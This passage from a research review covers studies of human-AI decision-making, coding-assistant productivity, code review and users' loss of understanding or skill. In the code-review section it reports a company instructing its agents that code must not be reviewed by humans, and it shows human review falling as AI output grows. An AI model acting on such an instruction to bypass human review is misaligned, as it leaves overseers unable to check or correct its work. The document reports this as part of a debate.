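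On 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the people alone 49.9 per cent. The best combination of the two was right 69.3 per cent of the time, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting a difference this small, so the combination may be no better than the AI alone.

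People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a perfect choice between their answers would have been correct about 78 per cent of the time. The rule achieved almost none of this gain because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence predicted whether its answer was right no better than chance. The program used the AI's answer for at least 93 per cent of questions, which saved people time but gave them little chance to improve the result.

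Xu and colleagues also took 122 questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7 per cent. It rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI's own answer was right, but the 5.3-point rise on the other questions was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, or following an AI when it is wrong. Participants did tend to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. But their accuracy didn't fall on the questions that the AI got wrong. The suggestions failed to help people find the AI's mistakes, which is a less serious problem than leading people to make new ones.

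The participants were members of the public, but some questions came from tests written for scientists. Experts might have found more of the AI's errors, though a stronger model would probably have made fewer errors to find. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

Professional forecasts give a similar result. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which people and language models predicted how business ventures would do. Combining the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. The researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so the participants had no chance to question the model or give it information it lacked.

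### The accuracy case for replacement

Together these results strongly support leaving the person out of some decisions. If an AI is more accurate than a person, both judge the same kind of evidence, and the person has the final say, she usually makes the decisions less accurate than the AI's own and spends time doing so. A company that keeps a reviewer so that "a human checks every decision" may be paying someone who adds mistakes.

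Telling the reviewer to trust the AI more only partly solves the problem. In the X-ray example, a doctor who always follows the AI raises the pair's score to 80, which the AI would have scored without her. To justify her time on accuracy alone, she has to find the AI's errors, which gets harder as they become rarer.

Deferral can reduce the time the doctor spends. Suppose the AI decides 80 of the 100 X-rays and passes the 20 it is least sure of to the doctor, who decides them alone. If these include 8 of the 10 that only she gets right and 4 of the 20 that only the AI gets right, the number of correct decisions rises from 80 with the AI alone to 84. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a deferral rule generally can't achieve this if it uses only each party's overall accuracy. The rule has to use information about the individual case, and in Xu and colleagues' tests the AI's confidence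 provided very little.

Some errors matter more than others, so the number of errors isn't always the right measure. Suppose the doctor corrects 8 of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules it 12 times, which lowers the number of correct answers from 80 to 76. If the 8 were missed fractures and the 12 new errors only send healthy patients for a second scan, most hospitals would still want her there. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where a few errors may do extreme harm. This exception applies only if people catch the serious errors in particular, and that needs evidence too.

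The case for using the AI alone is also weaker where people disagree about what counts as a right answer. Unlike whether a bone is fractured, the best opening for a letter or the right definition of a duplicate customer depends on what the user wants. An AI can't score well on such choices until someone tells it, or it works out, what the user would count as correct.

### From single judgements to shared work

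In a code editor or a document, a user and an assistant can do different parts of the work, so the ceiling from the X-ray example doesn't apply. They rarely answer the same question and then choose between their answers. Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis excluded tasks that a person or an AI could complete only with the other's help, where working together could help most.

Suppose that producing a useful program requires both understanding what the customer needs and writing correct code. The user gets the first part right 95 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent, and the assistant's figures are reversed. If errors in the two parts are independent, either would succeed 57 per cent of the time alone, but together they would succeed 90 per cent of the time if each did the part they are better at. To divide the work this way, they only need to know who is better at each part,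 which is much easier to find out than who is right in each case.

The advantage disappears if the assistant is better at both parts. If it gets the first part right 95 per cent of the time and the second 97 per cent, it succeeds alone in 92 per cent of cases. Giving the first part to a user who is right 90 per cent of the time lowers this to 87 per cent. Sharing the work might still save time, as it did in the Minecraft game, but it would no longer make the result more accurate.

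The direct evidence weakly favours dividing the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs that divided the work came closer to beating the better of the two alone, or beat it by more, than pairs that didn't (p = 0.031). The paper describes this comparison as exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split its low-confidence questions into smaller ones and pass the most uncertain parts to people. People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required a web search, but fell by almost 42 points on a set of difficult science questions. It didn't change on questions about deception, where the model wrote smaller questions about the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

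Dividing work between a person and an AI can fail because the division leaves out the part that matters. It can also take more effort than it is worth, as when the collaborative agents in Collaborative Gym ran out of steps. The players in the forest-fire game did better than the AI did alone, but only after the AI had removed their worst options.

The results on single judgements apply more directly when an agent finishes a piece of work and asks the user to approve it. She must then accept or reject one answer, and her review improves the result only if the faults she catches outweigh the good work she sends back. If she relies mainly on the agent's summary, she has little evidence that the agent lacked, and she may take its account as confirmation of what it did. In the mailing-list example, she could instead run the program on customers she knows are married couples, which would test it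 against something the agent didn't know.

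## Do coding assistants speed up programmers, and does it matter how much they take over?

An agent can build a whole feature while its user does something else, but she has to explain what she wants and check the result. An autocomplete suggestion takes only seconds to check but saves less work. If programmers gain by handing over more work, they should gain more from agents than from autocomplete. Researchers have measured the effects of both, but usually by comparing programmers who have an AI tool with programmers who have none.

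### Early trials of autocomplete

Peng and colleagues (2023) timed developers as they wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript that had to pass visible tests. Those who had GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, took 56 per cent less time than those who didn't. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles many programs in the model's training data.

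Cui and colleagues tested autocomplete on developers' ordinary work in three field experiments. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, put the resulting gain at roughly 26 per cent. No two tasks in ordinary work are the same, so researchers usually count output instead of timing tasks. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are sets of finished changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and merge into the shared program. Such counts can rise without any more work getting done, because a programmer can triple her count by splitting one change into three pull requests.

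The measured gain also depends on what is counted. Demirer and colleagues compared developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 with similarly active developers who hadn't. The subscribers made 36 per cent more commits, the small bundles of changes programmers save as they work, but only 11 per cent more pull requests. Autocomplete seems to have helped, but less with finished changes than with the small steps towards them.

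### Experienced developers in early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided the problem with counting by defining each task before using a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, an editor that offers autocomplete, chat and an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

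The measure was the change in average completion time:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI not allowed}]} - 1$$

A negative value means that tasks took less time with AI.

| | Change in time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
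| Measured | +19% |

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, after Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts before the coin toss. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about the effect of AI, even after they had finished.

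Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found some evidence for five:

- Developers expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI performed worse in them.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
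- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The evidence was against six other explanations, including that the editor was unfamiliar. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24 per cent slower when they used AI. It was unclear whether the remaining nine factors contributed. Lack of practice with Cursor may have slowed the developers, for example, but they showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of using it. With only 16 developers, the trial was too small to test each factor separately.

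An unreliable AI assistant is more likely to slow down a developer who knows the code well than one who doesn't. Suppose a developer can write a piece of code in 10 minutes. Instructing the AI, waiting and reading the result takes 3 minutes. She can use 44 per cent of the results after 4 minutes of cleaning up each one, and otherwise writes the code herself. On average she spends 3 + 0.44 × 4 + 0.56 × 10 = 10.4 minutes, slightly longer than without AI. A newcomer who needs 30 minutes to write the same code would spend 21.6 minutes with the AI, or 28 per cent less, provided he can check and clean up the result as quickly as she can.

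Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output or doing nothing on screen. The tools replaced some of the developers' work but also added the work of instructing and checking them.

The developers also wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so counting lines would have shown a large gain. Some of the extra code may have been useful, since developers who said that AI had led them to do more than the task required were slowed down less. But the tasks still took longer, and the developers hadn't planned the additions.

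The trial compared tasks where AI was allowed with tasks where it wasn't. When AI was allowed, developers chose between autocomplete, chat and the agent, and they used chat or the agent in most tasks. So the trial can't show whether the slowdown came from AI supporting the developers' actions or replacing them.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Tools and models soon improved, and METR began a second experiment in August 2025. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. These are the results METR (2026) published in February, next to those of the first trial.

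| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR describes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear effect.

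METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The main problem is that developers who expected the most from AI stayed away. A growing share refused to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, and the lower rate probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20 hours.

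A few missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 12, a saving of 60 per cent. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the experiment will show no saving. Some participants also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

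The time developers spend on a task has become harder to measure. Suppose a developer gives an agent one task and works on another for the 40 minutes the agent takes. If she reports 40 minutes for each task, she has recorded 80 minutes of work in 40. If she reports only the few minutes she spent on instructions, she may leave out time spent thinking about the agent's task. Records of what people type don't fully solve this. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which used the Claude Code sessions of seven staff members, notes that when an agent starts other agents, its messages to them can look like a person's.

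METR expects these problems to make its figures underestimate the benefit of AI. That is likely, but a developer's refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it saves time. The developers in the first trial thought they had been faster with AI when they had been slower, and some said that working with it took less effort. People might reasonably prefer easier work even if it takes longer. If joint performance includes the user's effort, reducing that effort is a real benefit even when it doesn't save time.

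### A direct comparison

Chen and colleagues compared a tool that supports programmers with one that does the work for them. In April and May 2025, 20 students worked for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot's autocomplete and chat, and for 40 minutes with the agent OpenHands. The order was random, and each student did the same type of task with both tools. Some fixed bugs or added features in real projects, while others collected information from the web and wrote programs to analyse it.

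Task correctness was on average 35 per cent higher with the agent, and students spent about half as much of their own time. Much of the saving came from letting the agent find errors and set up the software a project needed. All the students used Copilot at least weekly and none had used a coding agent, so the difference isn't due to experience with the agent. The researchers had chosen tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone, which suggests that the students contributed something to the correct solutions.

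This is the best evidence here that an assistant can help more by taking over more. But it is one small study, and three of the four researchers were affiliated with the company that makes OpenHands. Unlike METR's developers, the students had never seen the projects, so they had less knowledge that the agent lacked. They also had no colleagues who would have to review or maintain the code.

### When code outpaces its reviewers

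In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit the developers' spending on AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

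AI caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while the coworkers go from 20 to 23, the method attributes a rise of about 30 per cent to AI (1.5 divided by 1.15). By this measure, developers who used AI as heavily as they did in April 2026 submitted 1.46 times as many pull requests.

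Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods estimated the average effect of starting to use AI at about 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time.

The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of new features per developer more than doubled, and bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of those fixes repaired code that AI had just written. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, which wasn't significant. The smaller gain in older projects fits METR's first result, which also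 came from old and complicated projects.

All this code needed reviewing. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a reviewer's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. At the earlier rates, people would have commented on about 39 of the 100 and left 11 unreviewed. Of the 310, they commented on about 65 and left 99 unreviewed. Reviewers therefore did more work, while the number of pull requests that no person had reviewed grew ninefold.

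Changes that the company had labelled as written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues attribute the delay to limited reviewing time rather than to worse code.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out faults that take months to appear or code that becomes harder to change. The company's target also excluded reviewers' time and the price of the AI. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the $50 an hour that METR paid its participants, $856 would pay for about 17 hours of work.

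Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in projects used in AI research, people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI use less often than other pull requests, typically by about 8 percentage points. The number of reviewer comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of pull request. Less reviewing may also affect how well programmers understand their own software, which matters for reasons beyond speed.

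Programmers disagree about whether people should still review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck keeping companies from benefiting fully from AI, and another that insists people remain accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The company that He and colleagues studied could cut human review without an immediate rise in reversals, but the results don't settle the dispute because they don't show what the missing reviews would have found.

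### From lines of code to apps that people use

Demirer and colleagues tracked the gains from lines of code through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group was using the same tool without the researchers knowing. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after developers started using a tool. A release is a version of a program packaged for people to use.

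| Output | Autocomplete | Agent that the user supervises | Agent that works alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

The last column counts only the agent's contributions, as a percentage of what the developer produced before. The commits row adds up to the paper's headline figure, a gain of about 180 per cent from all three kinds of tool. The releases row adds up to only 30 per cent. No group of developers achieved either total, because the autocomplete figures come from people who started in 2022 and the agent figures from people who started in 2025.

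The percentages are also averages across people, so they give small contributors as much weight as large ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, although the total rises by only 11 per cent. For supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217 per cent in commits and the most active quarter 62 per cent. People also tend to try new tools when they are about to be busy. To check how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who had started using Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found 23 per cent more commits, a much smaller effect than that of supervised agents.

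### Why more code adds so little

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues treat software as the product of several layers of work, with lines of code at the bottom and releases at the top. AI can enter a layer in two ways. It can make the user's own work more productive, which they call augmentation, or it can produce work that the user then has to review, which they call partial automation. The useful work in a layer is

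$$e = B\,h_p + \min(a,\ \phi\, h_r)$$

where $h_p$ is the time the user spends producing work and $B$ is how much she produces per hour with AI's support. The agent produces an amount $a$, she spends time $h_r$ reviewing it, and each hour of review can approve an amount $\phi$.

Suppose a programmer writes 75 lines an hour with autocomplete and can review 200 lines of an agent's code an hour. In two hours she can write 150 lines or approve 400. If the agent produces 1,000 lines in that time, the other 600 add nothing until someone reviews them. The agent's code replaces her writing and complements her reviewing. If AI costs nothing to use, she should hand over the writing whenever an hour of review yields more good code than an hour of supported writing. METR's first group wrote quickly in projects they knew and had to repair much of what the AI produced, so handing over the writing often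 wasn't worthwhile.

Each layer then combines the output of the layer below with human effort. If that output grows by a factor $A$ and human effort stays the same, the next layer's output grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly a layer's output responds to the layer below, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between the lower layer's output and human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, which makes $\rho = -3$. An elasticity this far below 1 means code and human effort are strong complements.

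With autocomplete, lines of code grew to 3.28 times their earlier level. From that, the formula predicts 54 per cent more files (51 measured). Repeating the step for each layer gives 30 per cent more commits (36 measured), 19 per cent more pull requests (11), 13 per cent more projects (14) and 9 per cent more releases (10). Even if the number of lines became infinite, releases would rise by only 9.4 per cent, compared with 9.1 with autocomplete, so in this model autocomplete has already provided nearly all the benefit that faster writing can bring.

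Supervised agents raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice that limit. If the model is right, they must have helped with something besides writing code, and Demirer and colleagues point out that such agents can also summarise changes and highlight what reviewers need to see. An assistant that makes review faster could therefore do more for the final product than one that writes more code. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer similarly advises companies to find where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

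The model simplifies by using the same two values for every layer and holding fixed how people divide their time. Part of the pattern may also come from the measures, since agents tend to write longer code than people, which inflates the number of lines but not the number of releases.

Once software is released, people still have to want it. Before agents became common, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. Demirer and colleagues used ratings as a sign of how many people used the apps. All the apps launched in a given month together received about as many ratings in their first three months as those launched in a month before the increase, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79 to 86 per cent. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before. These figures leave out software that companies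 write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

### Is it the tool or the model?

The gains on GitHub are about three times as large for supervised agents as for autocomplete, which seems to favour replacement. The people who adopted autocomplete were more active to begin with, but that doesn't explain the difference, because among the most active quarter of each group, agents raised commits by 62 per cent and autocomplete by 21 per cent.

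A better explanation may be that the models improved. The autocomplete in this comparison ran on a model from 2022 and the agents on models from 2025. Demirer et al. found that early users of Claude Code gained much more once Anthropic released Opus 4.5, a stronger model, in November 2025. He et al. instead found that gains grew with each developer's experience of using AI. They couldn't separate the effect of experience from the effect of better models, because developers were using AI more every month as new models came out. When they tested a month without a release, they found as large a jump as in months with one.

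The company's records can't separate supporting tools from replacing ones either. Its developers mostly used Cursor before the target and Claude Code after it, so He and colleagues counted the first use of either as the start. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison. It studies people who already had access to autocomplete and chat when they began using Claude Code, and excludes those who had already used another agent. This isolates what an agent adds to the older tools, but doesn't show what would have happened if those tools had received the same new model.

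Most of this evidence doesn't show whether programmers gained because AI did their work or because it made their own work more productive. The Empower study compared two assistants built on the same model, but it didn't measure how quickly people finished. A stronger test would randomly assign two versions of an assistant built on the same current model, one that stops when the developer has a choice to make and one that completes whole tasks. It would set the tasks in advance and count reviewers' time and later repairs as well as developers' hours. Because nobody would have to work without AI, fewer developers would have a reason not to take part.

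## What happens to users' understanding and skill when the assistant does the work?

A trial that ends with the last task misses part of the assistant's effect, even if it counts every hour of review and repair. How well a programmer does later tasks depends partly on what she learned from earlier ones. If an assistant wrote the code for her, she may be less able to tell the next assistant what to do, find its mistakes or work without it.

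### Winning the first task and losing the sum

Suppose a programmer has two tasks in the same project. For the first, she can use an assistant that writes the whole program or one that leaves most of the writing to her. The table gives the value of each task minus her effort.

| Assistant for the first task | First task | Second task, if she works alone | Second task, if an assistant does it and needs no checking |
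| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaces her | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Supports her | 7 | 6 | 9 |

The assistant that replaces the user does 2 points better on the first task than the one that supports her. If she then has to do the second task alone, she does 3 points worse because she learned less, so the total is 12 with replacement and 13 with support. If an assistant also does the second task and nobody has to check its work, the total is 18 with replacement and 16 with support.

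So the answer depends on whether she will later have to work without the assistant or check what it does. Let $G$ be the gain from replacement now, $D$ the later loss if she needs the missing skill, and $q$ the probability that she will need it. Replacement is better if

$$G > q\,D$$

Here $q$ must therefore be below two-thirds. The same formula applies to checking, where $q$ is the probability that the second program has a fault she would find only if she had written the first one herself. If the lesson would have helped her with three later tasks, the threshold drops to two-ninths, or 22 per cent.

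The formula for joint performance can account for all this, but only if it covers enough time to include the later tasks and its state includes what the user knows. A model that holds the user's policy fixed, as Fern and colleagues' does, can't represent her learning or forgetting.

### Programmers who didn't write their own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers understand their code when an agent writes it. They recruited 59 computer science students in the United States and kept the 54 who passed attention checks. The students averaged over five years of coding experience and 16 months of coding with AI. They had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses on a 5 by 5 board, in which each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column.

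Each student was randomly assigned either an agent or a chatbot, both running on GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's files directly, and the student could accept or reject its changes. The chatbot couldn't access the files and offered only general help and snippets of a few lines, so the student had to do the writing.

Students with the agent finished sooner, and their pages met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, which they could no longer see except for the snippets in the questions.

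| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but not equally worrying. People naturally recognise code they have typed, and a programmer can look up a name, but not knowing what a piece of the program is for is more serious. The last question comes closest to testing what a programmer needs to know before changing something, and the groups scored about the same on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this question may have been too easy, or that students with the agent understood how the page behaved without knowing the code.

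The students then had 20 minutes to extend their pages with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, and this time everyone had the chatbot. Those who had used the agent earlier met about 4 percentage points more of the new requirements, but the plausible range is from 16 points fewer to 24 more. Balepur and colleagues estimate that these students gained about 18 points from starting with a better page and lost about 20 from understanding it less well. The study did not randomly assign levels of understanding, so these two estimates are less certain than the overall comparison.

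In terms of the two-period example, the agent group did better on the first task and about equally well on the second, so it did better overall. The experiment shows that an agent can reduce understanding, but not that the loss outweighs the gain. The chatbot group would probably have done better on the extension if both groups had started from equally good pages, but better code is part of what an agent provides. A real project might also need fifty extensions rather than one, which would give weaker understanding more chances to cause problems.

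Reviewing the agent's changes carefully didn't fully make up for not writing the code. The seven students who sometimes accepted changes file by file averaged 78 per cent on the questions, compared with 62 per cent for the six who sometimes accepted them just by sending the next prompt. The seven had also known more about web programming beforehand, yet they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Nearly 80 per cent of prompts to the agent just copied the task description. Students who used the agent recognised that they understood less but still preferred it.

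### Learning a new library

A programmer can understand her own program without gaining a skill she can use in the next one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested for such a skill in 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had 35 minutes for two tasks, including a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half of them had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

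The developers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research. (In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which wasn't a significant difference. But four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

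The developers used the assistant in very different ways, which the average does not show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers into six groups.

| How they used the AI | Developers | Minutes | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
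| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The first three groups did about as well as people without AI, or better, and took no longer. The AI wrote the first group's code too, but the two developers in that group still learned because they went on to work out what the code did. The last group wrote more of its code itself but left the AI to find the errors, and it learned the least.

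Each group had two to seven people, so the scores are only suggestive. The developers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better at learning. All of them were told to work as fast as they could. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show what they would remember a month later.

### A mathematics class and four endoscopy centres

At school, only the second period counts. A solved practice problem has no value in itself, so $G$ is 0, and students sit their exams alone, so $q$ is 1. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, held in autumn 2023 according to PsyPost. One group practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a tutoring version that included input from teachers and gave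 hints rather than answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A third had no AI.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students did 48 per cent better in practice with an ordinary AI assistant and 127 per cent better with a tutoring version. Once they lost access, students who had used the ordinary assistant did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutoring version largely avoided this loss. Bastani and colleagues think students had used the ordinary assistant as a "crutch". The tutoring version protected students' learning without reducing their gains in practice. But avoiding harm is a modest result after a 127 per cent gain, and it shows that practice scores are a poor measure of learning.

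These students failed to gain a skill, whereas deskilling, in its strict sense, means that people lose a skill they already had. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. Four endoscopy centres in Poland had introduced software that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

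| | Examinations without AI | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 22.4% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so a lower detection rate matters to patients. The 19 doctors were all experienced, and the 6-point drop has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors still did the examinations and the software took over only part of the searching, so even a tool that looks like support may weaken the skill it replaces.

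But nobody randomised when the centres introduced the software. The patients examined without it may have differed before and after, and the season or some other change at the centres may have affected the result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. Those who had trained with such software performed better colonoscopies later. This evidence is weaker still, because the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists. Both results could be true if the software shows beginners what they would have missed and lets experts search less hard.

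### Keeping the programmer involved

Giving people an agent's work to review doesn't ensure that they think about it. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use an agent to write a script for handling Excel files. The engineers paid close attention while planning the task, but less and less once the agent was working. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did. Four people are too few to show how common this is, but the pattern suggests that an assistant should ask for the user's thoughts early.

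Aporia, the system that keeps a programmer's choices in a Decision Bank, asks its questions before it writes any code. Suppose the organiser of an academic conference wants to restrict who can see a submitted paper's details. Aporia shows her a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, each with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. She answers yes, and the question reminds her that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either, so she adds that. Aporia then writes tests to check that the finished program follows her decision. An ordinary agent might have made the decision itself in the middle of a long plan, which she could have approved without noticing.

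Kasibatla and colleagues compared Aporia with Claude Code, running both on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fourteen programmers spent 25 minutes with each, adding features to conference software. They then described from memory the rules their programs followed, such as who could see which information, and the researchers checked the descriptions against the code.

| | Aporia | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
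| Rules described per person | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Share described wrongly | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the program but not described | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Participants gave significantly fewer wrong descriptions with Aporia, averaging about 0.5 per person compared with 1.25 with Claude Code. Such errors can matter, as when one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, although the program let them open the paper itself. The difference in the last row wasn't significant. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, but the mental effort they reported didn't differ significantly.

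However, the questions didn't always make participants think. One admitted to just clicking yes on some, and most didn't engage much with the tests. The researchers also chose tasks that involved many decisions, and participants said they would rather use an ordinary agent for small edits or when their goals were clear. The study measured how well people knew what their programs did, which helps them direct and check an agent. It didn't test whether they could later write such a program themselves, and there is little reason to expect that they could, since Aporia leaves the writing to an agent.

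Other assistants are designed to help users learn. In a test of *AI Cosmos* (2026), one such system, people learned 0.56 standard deviations more in a session than with a plain assistant (interval 0.10 to 1.05). Its advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was smaller and could be due to chance, so much of the benefit may come simply from instructing a model to teach. Some products already have settings for this, including Claude Code's Learning mode and ChatGPT's Study Mode.

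Designers can also make help slightly harder to get. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed. People who were struggling may have asked more, which would explain part of the difference. Balepur and colleagues suggest that when a user pastes in a task description, an agent could nudge her to review her code and restate the request in technical terms. But the students' preference for the agent suggests that many users would switch such a feature off.

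### Skills that people may no longer need

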